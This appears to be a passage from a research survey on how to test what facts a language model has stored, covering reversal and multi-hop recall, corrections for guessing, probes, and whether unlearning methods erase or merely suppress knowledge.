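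A model can also learn to write down helpful facts for another model. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model with seven billion weights a question and a few related facts, and rewarded it for adding facts that let an unchanged copy of itself answer correctly. On multi-step questions from HotpotQA, the copy's accuracy rose from 32.7 to 40.9 percent. A language model judged that more than half of the added facts contained knowledge the Qwen model could not state when asked directly. But on three sets of one-step questions, the same training raised accuracy by only 0.8 to 2.4 points.

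## What right and wrong answers show about a model's knowledge

In the companion study that contains their reversal test, Allen-Zhu and Li explain that the same answer can have different causes. Their example is whether Joe Biden was born in an odd year. A model that correctly answers no may have worked this out from the year 1942, or it may have seen an equivalent question in training. A model that answers yes may not have stored the year, may not understand "odd", or may have stored both but fail to combine them. A model that guesses will also be right about half the time.

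### What a wrong answer leaves open

Suppose a model answers "Denver" when asked for Anya Briar Forger's birth city. There are at least four possible reasons:

1. The weights don't contain the fact.
2. The weights contain it, but link it to her birth date or to the text of her biography instead of her name.
3. Later training has suppressed it.
4. Her name can bring the fact up, but this question doesn't, perhaps because of its direction, language or wording.

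In all four cases the model fails to produce the answer. This differs from deliberate withholding, where the model could give the answer but refuses or gives a false one.

Further tests can narrow down the reason. If the model continues Anya's biography with "Princeton", it has stored the fact. If a copy saved before the last round of fine-tuning answers correctly, the fine-tuning probably suppressed the fact. If another wording or some thinking produces the answer, the way the question was asked caused the failure. A missing link to the name is the hardest reason to establish, because most of the evidence for it consists of failed attempts to get the answer. Allen-Zhu and Li could make the case because they had written the training text and could test what a probe reads from the name alone.

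How likely it is that the fact is absent depends on the model. WikiProfile's figures allow a rough estimate for facts that a model doesn't know without thinking:

P(not stored | not known) = not stored / (not stored + stored but not known)

For GPT-5 this is 4.7 / (4.7 + 33.7), or 12 percent. For the four-billion-weight Gemma 3 it is 57.1 / (57.1 + 32.5), or 64 percent. So the same failure is weak evidence that GPT-5 has not stored a fact, but fairly good evidence for the small model. Both figures depend on WikiProfile's lenient test for storage and its choice of facts, and would differ for facts that rarely appear in text.

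### What a right answer leaves open

A model may answer correctly by extracting a stored fact, but also by recalling a memorized question, inferring the answer or guessing. For example, a model asked for the native language of someone called Jean Marais can answer "French" without having stored anything about him. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to exclude such answers by dropping every fact that a model could predict without using critical parts of the prompt.

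Guessing is easier to correct for if its success rate is known. If a model knows a share k of the answers and gets the others right with probability g, then

score = k + (1 − k)g, so k = (score − g) / (1 − g)

On a test with four options, g, the chance of answering correctly without knowing the answer, can be higher than the usual assumption of 0.25. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest option scores 46 percent on WMDP-Bio, a set of biology questions that researchers use as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A model that scores 60 percent on such a test would know 47 percent of the answers if g were 0.25, but only 26 percent if g were 0.46. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

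If nobody could guess or infer the answer to a question, a right answer shows that the fact is stored in the model's weights. It doesn't show that the model extracted the fact from ordinary text, because the model may have memorized the question along with its answer.

### Eight tests compared

| Test | What success can show | How it may overstate knowledge | How it may understate knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
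| One plain question | The model can recall the fact when asked in this way | The model may have memorized the question or guessed | Another wording might have worked |
| Several wordings and directions | The model recalls the fact reliably | Training may have included all the versions | One slip counts as ignorance, and a one-way link fails in reverse |
| Multiple choice | The model recognizes the answer | The options give clues, and a link from the answer to the subject is enough | The format or the wrong options may mislead the model |
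| Completing the source passage | The fact is in the weights in some form | The model may infer the answer from the passage | The model may have learned the fact from other texts |
| Many samples | The model can produce the answer at least occasionally | Enough guesses will hit many dates and common names | A stored answer may be too improbable to appear |
| Thinking before answering | The model can reach the fact through other things it recalls | The model may deduce the answer instead of recalling it | Invented details may lead it to a wrong answer |
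| Probe on hidden states | The hidden states carry information about the fact | The probe may have learned the fact itself, or may read plausibility | A simple probe misses facts stored in a complicated form |
| Fine-tuning on some facts, testing on held-out ones | The weights contained the held-out facts beforehand | The two sets may share patterns that help with guessing | The practice may not reach the held-out facts, or may suppress them |

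The last test comes closest to a search of the weights, and success on it is strong evidence of stored knowledge. If the held-out facts can't be inferred from the practice facts, a model that states them correctly must have stored them already.

A wrong answer is much weaker evidence about what a model knows than a right answer. After fine-tuning on practice questions, the biography models still wrongly answered questions about people whose biographies they could recite, so someone who saw only their scores would have concluded that the models lacked the facts. The practice can also make a model less able to state facts it has stored, especially if it includes facts the model doesn't know.

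To interpret a failure, researchers need to know whether the same fine-tuning works on a model that certainly stores comparable facts in a similar way. They can easily test this with invented biographies, but it is hard to test with facts from the web.

### Stating a fact and using it

A model can also recall a fact but be unable to use it. Allen-Zhu and Li studied this in models that had learned five varied, shuffled biographies of each person. The models could state nearly every birth date and 98 percent of the majors. The researchers fine-tuned them on questions that require one simple operation, then tested them on questions about other people. Some questions asked whether a person was born in an even month, and others required comparing two people's birth months or majors. For the majors, the researchers made up a "luckiness" ranking from 0 to 99, with Communications at 28 and Music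 at 99.

In one version, the model had to answer immediately. In the other, half of the practice examples stated the relevant facts before the answer, and the model did the same in the test. These are the results after practice on 50,000 people:

| Task | Guessing | Immediate answer | Fact written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Which of two birth months is later? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
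| Luckiness of the major, modulo 5 | 20.0% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Which of two majors is luckier? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| Difference in luckiness between two majors | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

Allen-Zhu and Li's conclusion that models fail at even a single step unless they write the fact down is too strong for birth months, where the model's immediate answers eventually became quite accurate. But the model learned very inefficiently. Twelve examples are enough to show which months are even, yet after practice on 10,000 people it was right only 75.9 percent of the time. With majors it hardly improved on guessing, and a larger model did no better at ranking them after 2.5 million examples.

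When the model wrote the fact first, most of its remaining errors came from recall. If it states the right month with probability h and otherwise guesses, its accuracy should be

h + (1 − h) / 2

After practice on 10,000 people, h was 91.0 percent, which predicts an accuracy of 95.5 percent. The measured accuracy was 94.2 percent, so the model could classify a month almost perfectly once it was written out. Seeing written facts during practice helped only slightly when the model then had to answer immediately, raising accuracy on even months from 75.9 to 80.3 percent. Fine-tuning the model beforehand to state the facts also made little difference.

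One likely reason is that the model recalls the fact too late to use it. In Geva and colleagues' account, the upper layers extract the attribute from the subject's hidden state, so few layers remain to work out whether October is an even month. Writing "October" gives the model another pass through all its layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work that similarly found that a model may correctly retrieve the intermediate fact in a two-step question, but its higher layers often don't use it. The failure is not universal, since Mehri and Schütze's models learned to map a place's continent to an animal without naming the continent, at least for relations that were easy to infer from the subject's name.

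GPT-4 gave the birth dates of 99 percent of 4,779 celebrities correctly, but when Allen-Zhu and Li asked whether each was born in an even month, it was right 50.7 percent of the time and wrong 48.5 percent of the time. It could determine whether the sum of two numbers up to 12 was even without writing down the sum, so the arithmetic was not the difficulty. When it compared the birth dates of two celebrities, it was right for 81.6 percent of all pairs but only 52.3 percent of pairs born between 1900 and 1910. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the amount of training data explains this difference. But dates within one decade are also closer together, so a rough idea of when each person lived is not enough to compare them.

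They report that later models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7, still failed on the same examples, but give no accuracy rates for these models. Newer models are clearly better at combining facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died, and required an immediate answer. GPT-4 got 9.7 percent right, Claude Opus 4 got 17 percent and Gemini 3 Pro got 46 percent. With filler text, a count from 1 to 300, the last two scored 31 and 60 percent. Always giving the most common answer would score less than 5 percent.

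Gemini 3 Pro also correctly added an atomic number to someone's age at death 91.5 percent of the time. Its thinking can't be switched off in the normal way, so Greenblatt used a workaround. He says there is a small chance that hidden thinking raised its scores.

Combining facts from memory remains harder than combining facts in the prompt. The models in *ImplicitHop* that often failed two-step questions from memory got all of them right when the prompt stated the facts alongside 16 sets of irrelevant ones. They answered no more than 12 percent of four-step questions correctly from memory. How a model learned the facts also affects whether it can combine them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Llama 3 and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts they had learned in fine-tuning, but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

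Small models may be unable to combine two facts even when they are given both. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, Allen-Zhu (2026) gave models with up to eight billion weights the birth years of three people and three statements, each saying that another person was born in the same year as one of those three. The models could repeat a directly stated year at least 99.1 percent of the time. When they had to infer a person's birth year from someone else's, most scored close to the 33.3 percent expected from guessing, and only the largest transformers reached about 50 percent. Some of the biography models' failures may therefore have little to do with how the facts were stored.

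None of these newer studies repeats the even-month test on a frontier model from late 2026. Users would rarely notice the problem, because current models usually think before they answer and can write down the month while thinking. The problem matters more to researchers who turn thinking off, because a wrong answer to "Was she born in an even month?" is then weak evidence that the model doesn't know her birthday.

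### Claims that a model has lost its knowledge

Unlearning methods train a finished model to stop giving out knowledge that developers don't want it to have, such as a person's private data or dangerous science. Researchers often judge these methods by how far the model's multiple-choice accuracy drops. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) points out that a model may choose wrongly because the method removed the knowledge, merely changed how the model ranks the options, or damaged its ability to write coherent text. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) also measures how much less probable the right answers become. This is more sensitive than counting wrong choices, but the right answers would also become less probable if the method suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

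Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949 instead, a model that had truly lost the year should end up with the same weights, apart from random variation in training. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ is the set of weights before unlearning, U the unlearning method, Y the right answer, and I how much one reveals about the other.

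Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger used a held-out test. They applied three unlearning methods to a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights, retrained it on some of the facts it had supposedly lost, and tested it on others that could not be guessed from them. For facts from pretraining, its accuracy returned to at least 88 percent of what the original model scored after the same retraining, which means the unlearning methods had hidden most of the knowledge rather than removing it.

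That percentage includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70 percent on four-option questions, for example, 88 percent of that would be 61.6 percent. Guessing alone would be expected to earn 25 points. Subtracting those from both scores would leave 36.6 of 45 points recovered, or 81 percent, which would support much the same conclusion.

By contrast, accuracy on invented birthdays, which the model had learned in fine-tuning, recovered to less than 35 percent of the original after two of the three methods. That is about what guessing would produce. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes the changes easier to undo. A developer who tests an unlearning method on newly taught facts may therefore overestimate how well it works on facts from pretraining.

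They also caution that failing to recover facts doesn't prove they were removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not bring back the rest. They tested one difficult case, a model trained to hide certain people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays rose from 35 to 83 percent after retraining, so the test can find some selectively hidden facts.

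In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests can also seem to recover knowledge the model never had. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model, on some questions from a popular set about invented authors. The model was released before the set existed, so it could not have stored anything about those authors, yet its accuracy on the other questions rose significantly. The questions must share patterns that help with guessing, so some of what looks like recovered knowledge may be new. Deeb and Roger had checked for this with their invented birthdays, and a model that had never seen those birthdays reached only 31.2 percent after retraining. But this check doesn't cover the real facts.

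Measured accuracy also depends on how the model gives its answer. When Feng, Xu and colleagues used an optimized prompt to recover unlearned biology knowledge, accuracy was 53.9 percent when they looked at which answer letter the model preferred and 26.3 percent when it had to write the answer. They conclude that current tests may both overstate and understate how much a model has forgotten.

Work from 2026 nevertheless gives more reasons to doubt that unlearned models have really forgotten. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that these models tend to recover forgotten content when fine-tuned on harmless data that doesn't contain it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) cites studies in which knowledge came back when researchers fine-tuned a model for a single step or stored its weights at lower precision. Neither change seems likely to teach a model many specific facts,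 so unlearning more plausibly suppressed the knowledge than erased it.

Models that never learned the material behave differently. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing documents about certain biology topics. Their stricter filter removed 8 to 9 percent of the training documents. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change these models' scores on the removed topics, although it quickly undid safeguards added to a finished model. The filtered models were also substantially resistant to relearning the topics from 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The researchers measured relearning with questions, though, and models often learn more from a text than they can state when questioned.

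The filtered models could still answer questions about the removed topics when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A claim that a model lacks dangerous knowledge therefore applies only to its weights, and the model may still be able to use such knowledge if it finds it with a search engine.

A developer who makes such a claim needs a baseline, ideally a similar model trained without the relevant texts. If both models respond similarly to new question formats and to harmless fine-tuning, the claim is plausible. If the unlearned model recovers the knowledge much faster, it probably still stored some of it. A low score on one test can't distinguish these cases.

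### The dispute over "knowing"

Some disagreements about what models know are about the meaning of "know". When Fierro and colleagues surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, the two groups preferred different definitions of knowledge. Researchers who study language models don't agree on a definition either.

The most permissive standard credits a model with a fact if any attempt to extract it succeeds. Under Petroni and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank definition, one sentence that the model completes with the right word is enough. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) similarly says that a model has mastered a piece of knowledge if it correctly answers the corresponding question. The best argument for this standard is that a right answer nobody could guess shows that the information was in the model, while a failure has many possible causes. One success may also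 be enough to leak a person's address. But the standard gets weaker with every attempt, because a lucky guess becomes more likely. A model with a 5 percent chance of guessing an answer will get it right at least once in 20 independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.

Calderon and colleagues instead require reliable answers across wordings and directions. This is closer to ordinary usage, since we would hesitate to say that a student knows a capital city if the student can name it only when the teacher uses one particular phrase. Fierro and colleagues discuss a stricter definition, in which a model believes a statement only if it also believes everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it. A model that can give Anya's birthday but can't say whether the month's number is even would fail this test. Every person would fail it too, because nobody believes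 everything that follows from their beliefs. A milder version requires the model to believe only the relevant consequences. For instance, a model that learns that Lionel Messi has changed teams should also know which league he now plays in.

Gekhman and colleagues' measures, K and K*, count a fact as known to the extent that the model ranks right answers above wrong ones. Ranking has the advantage of separating what a model has stored from its word choices, such as how it splits probability between two names for the same city. But ranking is a form of recognition, which many people would not call knowing.

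It is sensible to judge a product only by the knowledge its users can get out of it. Someone who asks a chatbot for the dose of a medicine gets the same wrong number whether the right one is missing, suppressed or ranked first somewhere in the hidden states. But what is usable depends on the user and the settings. Thinking, for example, makes more facts usable without any change to the weights, and someone who can retrain the model may be able to use a fact that customers can't get out of the chatbot.

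The standard for knowing a fact should therefore depend on the claim. A developer who says that a model is reliable should have to show that it answers correctly however people ask, while one who says that dangerous knowledge is gone should have to show that no reasonable attempt brings it back. If the strict standard applied to both claims, a developer could say that a model doesn't know a fact even when it answers three of WikiProfile's four questions correctly.
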